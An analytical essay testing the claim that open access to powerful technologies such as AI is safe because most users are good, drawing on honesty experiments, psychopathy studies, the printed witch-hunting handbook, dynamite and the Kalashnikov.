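# Are Widely Available Powerful Technologies Used Mainly by People with High Moral Ideals?

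## The claim and the argument behind it

Open access to a technology means that anyone can obtain it, use it and often alter it without the maker's permission. People who favour open access to powerful technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), often argue that most people are good, so most users will be good and can together contain the rest. Sam Altman made this argument in December 2015, when he and Elon Musk had just announced OpenAI, then a non-profit research organisation. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether they would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used their work. Altman answered that people are already protected against Dr. Evil because the good ones are in the majority and "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements". He thought many AIs would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the exchange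 at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and replied that openness would let the most careless developer set the pace of research.

### The 2015 answer and its later versions

Altman was comparing a future in which many people have AIs of roughly similar strength with one in which there is a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else". If Dr. Evil gets that single AI, nothing can counteract him. Musk had also described the choice to Levy as one between many AIs and a small number, and he preferred many, especially if each could be an extension of some individual's will. That condition matters because the goodness of most people affects what many AIs will do only if each AI does what its owner wants.

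Altman had raised the idea before the interview, in a June 2015 message to Musk included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He proposed that they build general AI and use it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". In public the founders added a qualification, writing on the OpenAI website that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). Altman went further with Levy, telling him that whatever the group developed would be available to everyone.

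Within a month Ilya Sutskever, one of the founding researchers, wrote to Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the organisation came closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) disclosed the exchange during a legal dispute with him. Willison (2024) reproduced more of the message, in which Sutskever argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and progress becomes very fast, publishing everything helps "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". Having many decent users would address this worry only if they could stop that one person in time.

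Altman has kept returning to the argument. Axios' *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI* (2025) reported that in November 2025 he told an audience in San Francisco that AI "could go really wrong" and that he hoped for "way more good AI that can counteract the bad". In 2015 he had described that outcome as far more likely, rather than as a hope. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) again preferred power to be decentralised among people rather than held by a few companies. He called OpenAI's early worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, misplaced. But he also wrote that very capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen, that defending against this would take the whole of society, and that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

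Two months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) argued in *Built for broad benefit* that the safer future is one with broadly distributed power. They compared AI to the car, which they said became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests around it. The comparison is reasonable, but it changes the original argument, because licensing authorities and police restrain dangerous drivers, and the good will of other motorists plays little part.

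### Terms

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first holders to many users. A malicious user is someone who uses a technology intending to harm or defraud others, which excludes well-meaning people who cause accidents.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through its provider's service, and the provider can monitor use and withdraw access. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. A downloaded model has no such filter around it, and nobody can revoke access to it. *Media Monitor* also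 reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. In October 2026 the eight highest-ranked models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed, with open models a few months behind.

Wide access and open weights are different things, although the 2015 interview did not distinguish between them. Altman spoke then of open source, but when OpenAI defended its record in 2024, it pointed to a free service with hundreds of millions of users, which is wide access to a closed model. Someone who believes that most users are good could use that belief to argue for either policy.

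The user share is the fraction of users who are malicious, the use share is the fraction of uses that are harmful, and the harm share is the fraction of total harm that a given group causes. If the user share is one per cent, the other two could still have almost any value.

### Six premises

Altman's reply to Levy was a few spoken sentences, and it leaves steps out. Written in full, the argument for open access from the goodness of most people needs something like this:

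1. Most people have decent moral ideals.
2. The people who take up an open technology resemble people in general.
3. So most uses of the technology are good.
4. The harm from the remaining uses is small beside the good.
5. Well-meaning users can contain the others.
6. Restricted access would do no better.

Each line in the list adds its own assumption and can be false even when all the lines above it are true. The word "so" wrongly suggests that each line follows from the ones before it.

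The moral character of the general public can be a poor guide to that of a technology's users, because selection can make the users worse or better than the population. Suppose that nearly everyone in a country is decent, and that a new tool's only advantage over existing ones is that nobody can trace its user. People with something to hide have the most reason to install it, so its users may be much worse than the population. Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) observed in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that terrorist groups had made little use of the dangerous technical knowledge already publicly available, apparently because their members seldom had the skill to turn it into working systems.

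Even if most of a technology's users are decent, most of its uses may not be good, because some people use it far more than others. Imagine a messaging tool with a thousand users, of whom 999 send ten honest messages a day and one sends 10,000 fraudulent ones. That one user is 0.1% of the users but sends slightly over half of the messages. Counting malicious users also misses the harm that decent people do through carelessness or in the sincere belief that they are doing good.

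Counting uses also doesn't measure how much good or harm each one does. Altman and Pachocki mention help with a medical bill as a typical benefit of AI, and Altman's example of a grave risk is a new pathogen. No one knows how many people would have to get help with a medical bill to offset one pathogen, and the answer depends much more on how bad the worst feasible use is than on how rare it is. A technology whose worst use is a nuisance can satisfy the premise about harm even if a fairly high share of its uses are harmful, while one whose worst use is an epidemic might not satisfy it even if only one use in a billion is harmful.

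The premise about containment concerns ability, while the earlier ones concern character and results. Well-meaning users may greatly outnumber malicious ones and still lack the means, authority or warning to stop them. Harm can also stay small without any containment if the malicious users are few and incompetent. Evidence for the premise about containment counts somewhat towards the one about results, and vice versa, because an attack that defenders stop adds little to the harm. But defenders can eventually win after terrible losses, so effective containment would not establish how much harm there was.

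The comparison with restricted access is the part of the argument easiest to separate from the rest. Even if everything else is true, a closed service might still deliver nearly all the good uses while refusing some of the harmful ones. A person can consistently believe that almost everyone is decent and that access to some technologies should be restricted. Someone with a low opinion of humanity can also consistently favour openness, because they expect worse of whoever would control access. Goertzel and Pitt voiced this suspicion about self-appointed elites.

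Several current defences of open models do not depend on most users being good. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is about preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in December 2026, presents them as a means for activists to fight authoritarian rule. Activists are a small minority of users everywhere. The case for giving them good software depends on how much their work is worth and what the alternatives are, and it would hold even if most other users had no admirable aims.

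### Why "dual use" is too coarse

The premises assume that somebody could list a technology's good and harmful uses in advance. The ordinary notion of dual use rests on the same assumption, which Büscher and Kusche (2025) criticise in *Monitoring new and emerging technologies in order to prevent extremism and terrorist violence*. Isabel Kusche is a sociologist, and Christian Büscher works on technology assessment, the study of a technology's consequences while there is still time to influence them. They note that "dual use" once meant civil and military use, and now more often means benevolent and malevolent use. Scholars developed the concept mainly around nuclear technology and biotechnology, where governments can impose export controls and laboratories can adopt guidelines. Büscher and Kusche object that the term implies that developers and regulators can recognise a technology's dangerous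 potential. This is much less plausible for software, encryption, social media or AI, which people can use for very many purposes.

Büscher and Kusche propose speaking instead of affordances, the properties of a technology that a user perceives as making some action possible. Affordances depend on the person as well as the technology, and vary with the person's situation, aims and cultural knowledge. Somebody planning an attack may notice possibilities in a drone that its designer never would, and may overlook others that the designer finds obvious. No assessment made at release can therefore be complete, and Büscher and Kusche conclude that the sensible response is to keep monitoring the technology.

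They tried the approach in 2021 with a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They identified 64 suitable experts, of whom 25 joined the first round and 17 completed both. On machine learning, the respondents rated translation software, social bots, deepfakes and digital avatars as both useful to extremists and soon within their reach. In the written comments, which are more instructive than the ratings, one expert thought that Islamist groups would probably avoid digital avatars out of respect for senior ideologues, while right-wing extremists might well adopt them. The same person suggested that extremists could stay out of prison by using software that analyses court proceedings to find loopholes, which the researchers had not considered. Seventeen people's guesses are weak evidence about what extremists will do, and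 no extremist took part. But they illustrate the conceptual point, because one function can attract one violent group and repel another, and legal software that seems harmless can have a use that a list of dangerous technologies would omit.

A workshop the following year produced a clearer example. Participants imagined the metaverse, a proposed successor to the mobile internet built around virtual reality, first as ordinary users and then as extremists. Strong encryption and anonymity protected the ordinary users, but in a largely unregulated metaverse they also created what the experts called a "theme park" for extremists.

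Büscher and Kusche also sort intentions into three types: malevolent, benevolent and opportunistic. Malevolent people mean to harm others, while benevolent people try to control unwanted consequences. Opportunistic people are inventors or adopters who want a new product or a cheaper way of doing something, and who typically have to ignore side effects to succeed. This third type complicates the claim that most people are good, because a great many users of any technology presumably belong to it. They do not wish to do harm, but it would be a stretch to say that high ideals guide their use or that they are ready to contain anyone who does.

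Observers also disagree about which intentions to attribute to users. An activist who organises protests over an encrypted messenger sees herself as defending freedom, while her government sees her as attacking public order. Intentions are easy enough to judge in cases of fraud or murder, but in politics any estimate of the share of users with high moral ideals depends partly on who makes it.

### Who leans which way

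The dispute over open models became a public fight in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the leading closed ones. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft shared an open letter from 25 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, that urged Washington not to over-restrict the technology (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that limits would leave a few powerful groups in control of AI.

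Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not sign. It published its own position three days later. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote there that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. Yet he opposed banning American businesses from using them, because bad actors "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". That is a claim about who the users are, and it favours openness for one group of them. Fortune (2026) reported that in August he rejected the choice between regulation and wide distribution as a false one.

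OpenAI's position is less clear. Altman has expressed support for open models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly lobbied American regulators about the risks of these models, according to CTech's *The battle over open AI models intensifies*. The article also describes what each company stands to gain. Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations build and run models, Microsoft rents out the computing power, and Meta, which trails its rivals, benefits from openness. Restrictions on Chinese competitors would help OpenAI and Anthropic.

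Huang says that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, which is a claim about containment. Zuckerberg's argument is about who would hold power if open models were restricted, and Amodei's is about the damage a few users could do and the difficulty of stopping them. None of these executives is arguing about whether most people are good.

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin gives the general version of the rival thesis in *Power to the People: How Open Technological Innovation Is Arming Tomorrow's Terrorists* (2020). Büscher and Kusche quote her prediction that the next big thing in warfare may be "a bunch of little things used by ordinary people in new ways". Cronin argues that when powerful tools become cheap and common, violent groups get them along with everybody else and can be inventive in using them, which can be true even if most people are decent.

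## Moral ideals, good intentions and good effects

Someone who says that most people have decent moral ideals may mean that most people have convictions about right and wrong and will make some sacrifices to act on them. The speaker may also mean that most people wish others well, or that their actions benefit others. Ideals, goodwill and good results often go together in everyday life, so people rarely distinguish them, but each can occur without the others.

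The physician Benjamin Rush stayed in Philadelphia during the yellow fever epidemic of 1793, when many people who could afford to leave did so, and treated the sick at considerable risk to himself. He had both ideals and goodwill, but he bled and purged his patients heavily, which probably hastened some of their deaths. A man who kills his sister because he believes she has dishonoured the family also acts on an ideal, and may go to prison for it, but he doesn't wish her well. An easy-going official may wish everybody well but have no conviction that would stop him from signing whatever his superiors give him.

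People can also do good with neither ideals nor goodwill. A fisherman might phone several harbours from his boat to find out which is paying most. He wants money, but prices tend to be highest where fish is scarce, so he takes his catch to a town that is short of it. Adam Smith made this point in 1776, when he wrote that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. Much of the good that technology does comes about this way and requires no special virtue in its users. It does require honest weights, courts and competing sellers, because the fisherman could also profit from selling rotten fish if nobody could trace it to him. Where these safeguards work, the third step of the argument for open access, that most uses are good, could hold without the first.

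### Honesty and generosity

When researchers ask people about their moral ideals, they mostly learn how people like to see themselves. Experiments with real money are more informative. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had research assistants hand in 17,303 wallets at banks, museums, post offices, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant gave the wallet to an employee, said they had found it in the street and were in a hurry, and left. The wallets were transparent card cases containing a grocery list, a key and three business cards with the name and email address of a fictitious local man. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local currency. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

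Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the difference, since witnesses, security cameras and differences in American lost-property laws had no meaningful effect on the pattern. The team collected some of the reported wallets and found over 98% of the money still inside, so people weren't keeping the cash and returning the rest.

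Cohn and colleagues think people had two motives for returning the wallets. One is concern for the owner. When the researchers left the key, which is valuable only to the owner, out of the wallet, the reporting rate fell by 9.2 percentage points. The other is reluctance to see oneself as a thief. In surveys in the same three countries, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. This reluctance presumably depends on recognising the act as theft, so it may be weaker where a technology hides the victim or makes the wrongdoing look like something else.

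The team asked 299 people to predict the American figures, and on average they expected the return rate to fall as the sum rose: 73% for an empty wallet, 65% for the smaller sum and 55% for the larger. A group of 279 leading academic economists did somewhat better, but they didn't expect the rate to rise either. According to the World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* (2025), people are far too pessimistic about each other in general. In its comparison of the 40-country experiment with survey answers, the actual return rate was 1.8 times the expected one, and in an earlier experiment in Toronto, people expected 23% of wallets to come back when over 80% did. This supports the optimists, but the pessimism partly depends on how people are asked, because those guessing for Cohn's team were too optimistic about empty wallets.

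The experiment is better evidence about temptation than about the share of people who are honest. About half of the wallets with money brought no email, but this is only weak evidence against the view that most people are good, because an employee who sends no email hasn't necessarily stolen anything. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether they could recover the wallets. The email rate was similar to the original one, but many more wallets were kept safe than were reported by email. Countries' average reporting rates, which ranged from 14% to 76%, are therefore hard to read as a ranking of honesty. The people tested were also at work, behind a counter, and had just accepted responsibility for the wallet in front of a witness. As Scientific American noted, the experiment doesn't show what passers-by would do with a wallet they found in the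 street.

Economists have a simpler test of generosity called the dictator game. An experimenter gives one person some money and lets them decide how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of 131 papers. On average, the deciders gave away about 28%. A little over a third of them gave nothing, about one in six split the money equally, and about one in twenty gave all of it away. Most people, then, will give a stranger something for nothing in return, though usually less than they keep.

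Some versions of the game also let the decider take money from the stranger. Engel reported no significant effect of this option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's analysis, found it otherwise robust, and concluded that people give substantially less when they could also take. One explanation is that people often give a little to avoid looking mean, and giving nothing seems less mean when they could have taken the stranger's money. A powerful technology also gives its users more things they can do to strangers. People who behave generously with their present options might behave less generously with more of them, although a laboratory game played for a few dollars is only suggestive evidence of this.

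### How many people lack a conscience

Other studies instead estimate how many people have psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by lack of remorse, shallow emotion and deceitfulness, often together with behaviour that breaks social or legal norms. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies covering 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of people have it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 7.9%. Prevalence in the individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

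Much of this spread comes from how researchers decide who counts as a psychopath. The standard instrument is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained assessor interviews the person, consults their files and scores 20 items. The total ranges from 0 to 40, and people who score 30 or more are usually classed as psychopaths. The psychologist Robert Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and its items include juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so a callous person with a clean record is unlikely to score 30. Studies that used the PCL-R or one of its versions gave a combined figure of 1.2%.

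Studies with other instruments gave 5.4%. Most of these used self-report questionnaires, with varying thresholds. Some researchers counted anyone who scored high enough on at least eight of 16 items. Others counted everyone more than two standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly 2% of the group used to set the average will exceed that second threshold, however kind or callous the group is. Most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so the share of people who have it depends on the cutoff, much as the share of people who are tall does.

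The estimate also depends on who is tested. Sanz-García and colleagues found 1.9% in samples from the general community, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% among employees of certain companies and professional bodies, though the last figure comes from only three studies with 668 people in total. When they included both instrument and type of sample in one regression, the type of sample remained significant and the instrument just missed significance. So part of the gap between 1.2% and 5.4% may exist because different kinds of people took different tests. All the samples came from seven Western countries.

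A technology with 100 million users who resemble the general population would have 1.2 million psychopathic users if the prevalence is 1.2%, and 4.5 million if it is 4.5%. Both figures fit the claim that nearly everyone has a conscience. But neither is an estimate of the number of malicious users, since many people with psychopathy never commit a crime, and most people who do serious harm don't have it. In the research on homicide offenders that Sanz-García and colleagues cite, only about 28% scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, the threshold for psychopathy.

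### Harm done for moral reasons

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai propose a theory of virtuous violence, in which most violence is morally motivated. By this they mean that the attacker feels at the time that the victim deserves to suffer or that the violence is a duty. The theory depends on an unusual definition of morality. In an interview, The Marshall Project's *Can Violence Be Virtuous?* (2015), one of them described morality as realising and improving the kinds of relationships that a person's culture regards as ideal. A father who beats a disobedient child, or a gang member who shoots someone over an insult, may be doing that by his own standards. The interviewer said that, by their account, more than half of urban homicides come from feuds and vendettas. Fiske and Rai add that explaining such violence does not mean approving of it.

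They apply the theory even to crimes that look purely selfish. Chris Knight, who reviewed their book for Times Higher Education, summarised their argument that armed robbery is a risky and inefficient way to pay the rent, so a robber who fires his gun is more likely to want status among his peers or revenge. This is one of the weaker parts of their case, because people who urgently need cash often make bad financial decisions, and a robber doesn't necessarily have a moral motive just because robbery pays badly.

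Fiske and Rai (2014) concede in *The dénouement*, a chapter of their book, that with the available data "there is no way to quantify the proportion of violence" that has moral motives. Their claim about "most" violence is therefore an impression formed by reading widely rather than a measurement. In another chapter, *The prevailing wisdom*, they accept that people usually have several motives at once, some pushing towards violence and some away from it. It is also hard to find out what violent people felt at the time, because they have a strong incentive to remember the harm they did as deserved. Fiske and Rai deny that moral motives are only excuses made up afterwards, but offenders' own accounts can seldom settle whether they are.

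The definition can also be disputed. If morality means concern for everyone's welfare, the gang member who shoots over an insult has poor moral ideals, however strongly he feels them. On that view, Fiske and Rai are wrong to call loyalty, honour and revenge moral. Much of this disagreement is about what the word "moral" means. Under either definition, many violent people believe that they are in the right, and an appeal to conscience won't stop someone who sincerely thinks the attack is right. The anarchists who threw bombs in the 1890s and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also believed that they served a higher purpose.

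Psychologists have studied the milder end of the same phenomenon. Linda Skitka works on moral conviction, a person's sense that their position on an issue rests on their basic beliefs about right and wrong. She and her colleagues distinguish it from a strong opinion and measure it by asking people directly. In their experiments, people with strong moral convictions kept more physical distance from someone who disagreed with them. They also tended to judge a decision by whether its outcome was right, and cared less whether the authorities had followed a fair procedure. Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler re-examined some of this evidence in 2008 and argued that fair procedures still matter to such people.

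Skitka's findings count against assuming that more conviction makes a person safer. Someone certain of being right may lose patience with the rules and compromises that keep disagreements peaceful. But the findings are no reason to wish for fewer people with ideals. Moving a chair away from an opponent is much less serious than hurting him, and strong convictions also make people more likely to vote.

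### Printing and the witch trials

The printing press let people with strong ideals reach others far away, and the witch trials are among the worst things some of them did with it. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries, but the authorities were fairly tolerant of them for most of the Middle Ages. In the fifteenth century, theologians and inquisitors developed a new theory that witches had made pacts with the devil and were conspiring against Christian society, and that rulers therefore had a duty to hunt them. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000.

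The theory was older than the press, but at first it circulated only among a small number of clergy. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, published *Malleus maleficarum*, the first printed handbook for witch-hunters. It combined the theology with practical instructions for investigating, interrogating and convicting suspects. Kramer addressed secular magistrates as well as churchmen, and he approved of torture, hearsay and indefinite detention, which courts ordinarily forbade. He also printed endorsements, including a papal bull and the approval of the theologians of Cologne. A magistrate who followed the book could believe that the highest moral authorities of his world supported him.

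Kramer's motives were mixed. In 1484 a chaplain summoned him to Ravensburg to investigate women whom people there blamed for bad weather and plague, and two of them were executed. The chaplain then obtained a better post in a nearby town and promoted a hunt that killed dozens. Other churchmen had obstructed Kramer's campaigns, and he used the book partly to reproach them. Ambition and spite were involved as well as zeal, which is consistent with Fiske and Rai's remark about multiple motives. Many of the officials who used the book had less to gain and presumably thought they were protecting their towns. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 when weighing charges against local residents, and in the early 1580s the authorities in Trier explicitly relied on it to justify their trials.

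Sociologists have tested whether the *Malleus* helped witch trials spread, using records from 553 cities in Central Europe, about a quarter of which held at least one trial. They estimated how a city's odds of holding its first trial in each year from 1400 to 1650 varied with the number of editions published in the previous ten years, the number of recent trials elsewhere and the city's position in the trade network. They also controlled for religious wars, weather and the form of city government. The odds of a first trial were roughly 30% higher when the number of editions in the previous ten years was about 2.8, one standard deviation above the average of about 1.1. Trials in nearby cities and having more trading partners also raised the odds. Poor growing seasons, which in older accounts led people to look for scapegoats, had no detectable effect.

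The statistics alone don't establish that printing spread the persecution. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that changed across the region in the same decades could produce the same association. A better test is to compare cities close to the presses that printed the *Malleus* with cities far away, and the researchers found no relationship when they did. They answer that books are easy to carry long distances, which is true, but the statistical evidence for the book's influence still depends on timing.

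Printers may also have issued the book because they saw that people already wanted witch trials. If so, we would expect many trials in the cities that printed it, but only five of the nine held any, and three of those five held none after 1489. This is evidence against local demand, though printers could have been serving readers elsewhere. Nobody knows how many copies of most editions were printed or who bought them, and the records leave out villages and small towns. The cases in Nuremberg and Trier, where officials are known to have had the book, are better evidence than the regression that it mattered. The most defensible view is that printing made an existing idea easier to adopt, and that seeing a neighbouring city act on it often mattered more.

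In the cities that printed the *Malleus*, it accounted for between 0.003% and 0.39% of all titles published from 1450 to 1650. Anyone counting the uses of the press would have correctly concluded that almost none of them promoted witch-hunting. Literate officials and clergymen put the handbook into practice, and even a suspicious ruler would not have thought to keep books from them.

### How high the ideals need to be

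If "high moral ideals" means ideals for which people regularly give up comfort and profit, then most users of any widespread technology almost certainly don't have them. Only about one in twenty people gave everything away in the dictator game, even though an experimenter had just handed them the money. A world with many more idealists wouldn't obviously be safer. Some would persecute people, as witch-hunters did, and even kind idealists could do damage by acting alone on a mistaken judgement, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

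A weaker version of the claim is much easier to defend. Most people won't seriously wrong a stranger for gain when they can see that it is wrong, and they will do a stranger a small kindness if they give up little by doing it. The wallet experiment and the dictator game both support something like this, and for most everyday technologies it is enough to conclude that most uses are harmless or good. People pick up a new tool mainly to do their work, talk to their friends or make some money. They are much more often like the opportunistic adopters Büscher and Kusche described, or like the fisherman, than like saints or psychopaths.

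But the weaker version doesn't support the premise about containment, because reporting a found wallet takes one email, whereas stopping a dangerous person may take skill, months of work and some courage.

Decency also depends on where people are. Cohn and colleagues found higher reporting rates in countries with inclusive political institutions, better education and values that extend moral duties beyond one's own group. These are correlations, and the Chinese replication is a reason to be cautious about the country figures. If those figures are even partly right, the same person may be more honest at a hotel desk in one country than in another, and a technology that reaches both countries will reach people who behave in both ways.

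## Which technologies violent groups take up

Someone who wants to kill chooses tools for different reasons from someone who wants to dig a railway tunnel or film a wedding. This counts against the second premise of the argument for open access, that the people who take up an open technology resemble people in general.

The share of a tool's users who are violent depends on how many ordinary people also want it. In a hypothetical country of ten million people, 1,000 (0.01%) are looking for a way to attack others, and half of those take up a new tool. If 5% of everybody else takes it up too, because it is useful at work, about 0.1% of its users are violent. That is ten times the share in the population, but still very low. If only one ordinary person in a thousand wants the tool, nearly 5% of its users are violent. If practically everybody has it, as with mobile phones, the violent share is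 about the same as in the population. So the premise is close to true for a technology with a mass market, but can be badly wrong for one that few people need.

### Why violent groups choose what they choose

Terrorists want an audience, so they have usually been quick to adopt new means of communication. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, trace this habit from nineteenth-century newspapers through television to social media. They argue that the same groups are much more conservative about methods of attack and prefer whatever is cheap, easy and readily available. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA used a Swiss pocket timer in many of its bombs. The manufacturer sold it to remind motorists when their parking meters would run out, so a shopkeeper could hardly have known which customers wanted it for a bomb.

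Adopting a technology takes people and time as well as money. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2019) argue in *Choose Your Weapon* that a group's goals and size explain much of its preference for one weapon over another. A small group can't spare several members for a project that may never work.

Skill is harder to get than instructions. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, use a distinction that Brian Jackson applied to terrorism, between explicit knowledge, which can be written down, and tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A manual for 3D-printing a gun contains explicit knowledge, while someone who has designed, printed and tested several guns, and knows why the early ones failed, has tacit knowledge. The Islamic State learned to build increasingly lethal vehicle bombs by trial and error, but the bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul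 in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had been killed, even though their successors presumably still had whatever the engineers had written down. Many groups get this kind of practical experience in wars. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), armed groups learn by fighting how to use a capability under real conditions and evade countermeasures, which they cannot learn from peacetime training.

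A group that already has guns and explosives also has little reason to experiment. A new weapon has to be enough of an improvement to justify the effort of learning to use it, and the old ones are often good enough for killing a politician or frightening a city. In 1894, at the height of the panic about dynamite, an anarchist assassinated the French president Sadi Carnot with a knife.

Finally, buying or practising with something unusual may attract the police. Rezwan Ferdaus, who had studied physics, planned in 2011 to attack the Pentagon with a remote-controlled aircraft, but the FBI arrested him before he could try. Some products also send information about their users to the manufacturer. Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist, writes that drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent the manufacturer their location whenever someone launched them, whereas Alfred Nobel collected no information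 on the groups that used his dynamite. Her comments appear in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), an exchange between Audrey Kurth Cronin and four academics about Cronin's book *Power to the People*.

Cronin's own theory, which she calls lethal empowerment, makes many of the same points. She distinguishes closed innovation, in which governments or scientific elites control access to a new technology, as they did with radar and nuclear weapons, from open innovation, in which members of the public can buy it, alter it and invent new uses for it. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review by a retired US marine officer, lists the traits that Cronin thinks violent groups look for in a weapon. They want it to be accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and effective. It also helps if the weapon works in many settings, combines well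 with other new technologies, has symbolic power and can be used in unexpected ways.

### Dynamite

Nobel invented dynamite for miners and engineers. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) describes it as the first high explosive that people could handle and set off safely. After Nobel patented it in 1867, mining and railway companies bought it in great quantities, though armies found it unsuitable for long-range artillery. Nobel tried to keep control of dynamite through patents and by building his own factories around the world, but competitors copied him, and eventually there were as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to restrict something that industry valued so much, even after a series of accidents and attacks. The public could buy explosives at a hardware shop or by post, and in Oregon dynamite sold for 36 cents a pound.

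Revolutionaries soon took up dynamite. According to Overland, an Australian magazine, the Irish Fenians used gunpowder to bomb Clerkenwell Prison in London in 1867, but switched to dynamite for their campaign of 1881 to 1885 because it was much easier to handle. In 1881 a Russian group called the People's Will killed Tsar Alexander II with small hand-carried bombs, a use no army had developed and the authorities did not anticipate. Anarchists then carried out hundreds of bombings in many countries. In 1920 a single bomb on Wall Street killed at least 30 people and wounded over 300.

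Dynamite's appeal was partly moral. The historian Tim Messer-Kruse, interviewed for BackStory's *Blasts from the Past*, says that it seemed to be "the great equalizer between the people and formal military forces". By the 1870s governments had become so much stronger than their citizens that even a united working class could not expect to win an uprising. In France, according to *No one is safe*, a chapter on the bombings of the 1890s, many readers of radical magazines were unemployed young men angry about recession and exploitative employers. One of them, known as Ravachol, set off explosives in Paris and inspired attacks on cafés and the Chamber of Deputies. Telegraph cables carried the news abroad and anarchist papers praised the bombers, so each success encouraged imitators. But anarchists disagreed about violence, as *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* stresses, and the bombers were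 a minority of the movement that newspapers blamed for them.

Cronin and her team collected 1,291 reports of bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. Hammes takes this as evidence that the attacks followed the spread of production. It may be, but the figure means little without a baseline, because we would expect most bombings to be fairly close to a factory even if the bombers had got their explosives elsewhere. A circle with a radius of 150 miles is larger than England and Wales combined, and manufacturers built their factories near mines, railways and ports, where there were also large towns, newspapers and discontented workers. It would be more informative to know whether bombings in a region became more common after a factory opened there.

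The effect of regulation is similarly hard to isolate. Hammes writes that controls on dynamite reduced bombings in Europe, while in the United States, which failed to regulate it, bombings continued until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. That is plausible, since a bomber who cannot buy explosives over the counter has to steal or make them. But European governments also expanded their police and pursued anarchists across borders in the same years, and historians give policing much of the credit for the decline.

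Hammes counts 216 bombings by anarchists and trade unionists in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year, in a country where almost anyone could buy dynamite. Most people have no use for high explosives, so the buyers were mainly miners, quarrymen and railway builders. Even if the true number of bombings was several times higher, bombers must have been a minute fraction of buyers. Cronin nevertheless credits dynamite with setting off the first global wave of modern terrorism, in which bombers and assassins killed or injured thousands of civilians.

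### The Kalashnikov

Rebels got the AK-47 by a different route. The Soviet army adopted Mikhail Kalashnikov's rifle in 1948, and Stalin kept it secret because he thought it gave his soldiers an advantage. The Soviet Union armed North Korea during the Korean War but did not supply it with AK-47s. Most foreigners first saw the rifle in 1956, when newspapers printed a photograph of a Hungarian insurgent holding one. According to criminologist Boyd Brown's account of Cronin's book, in Law and colleagues, Nikita Khrushchev then used the rifle as a kind of currency, because the rouble was worth nothing outside the Soviet Union and other governments were glad to have Kalashnikovs. Within a few years China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making them, and Yugoslavia had copied the design without permission.

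Insurgents all over the world got the rifles from those factories and from government stockpiles. The weapon was light and reliable, and recruits could learn to use it quickly. It let small units match government troops at close range, which was often enough because the insurgents usually chose when to start the fight. Cronin estimates that the rifle, which appears on the flag of Mozambique, has spread five to ten times as widely as its nearest rival, the American M-16.

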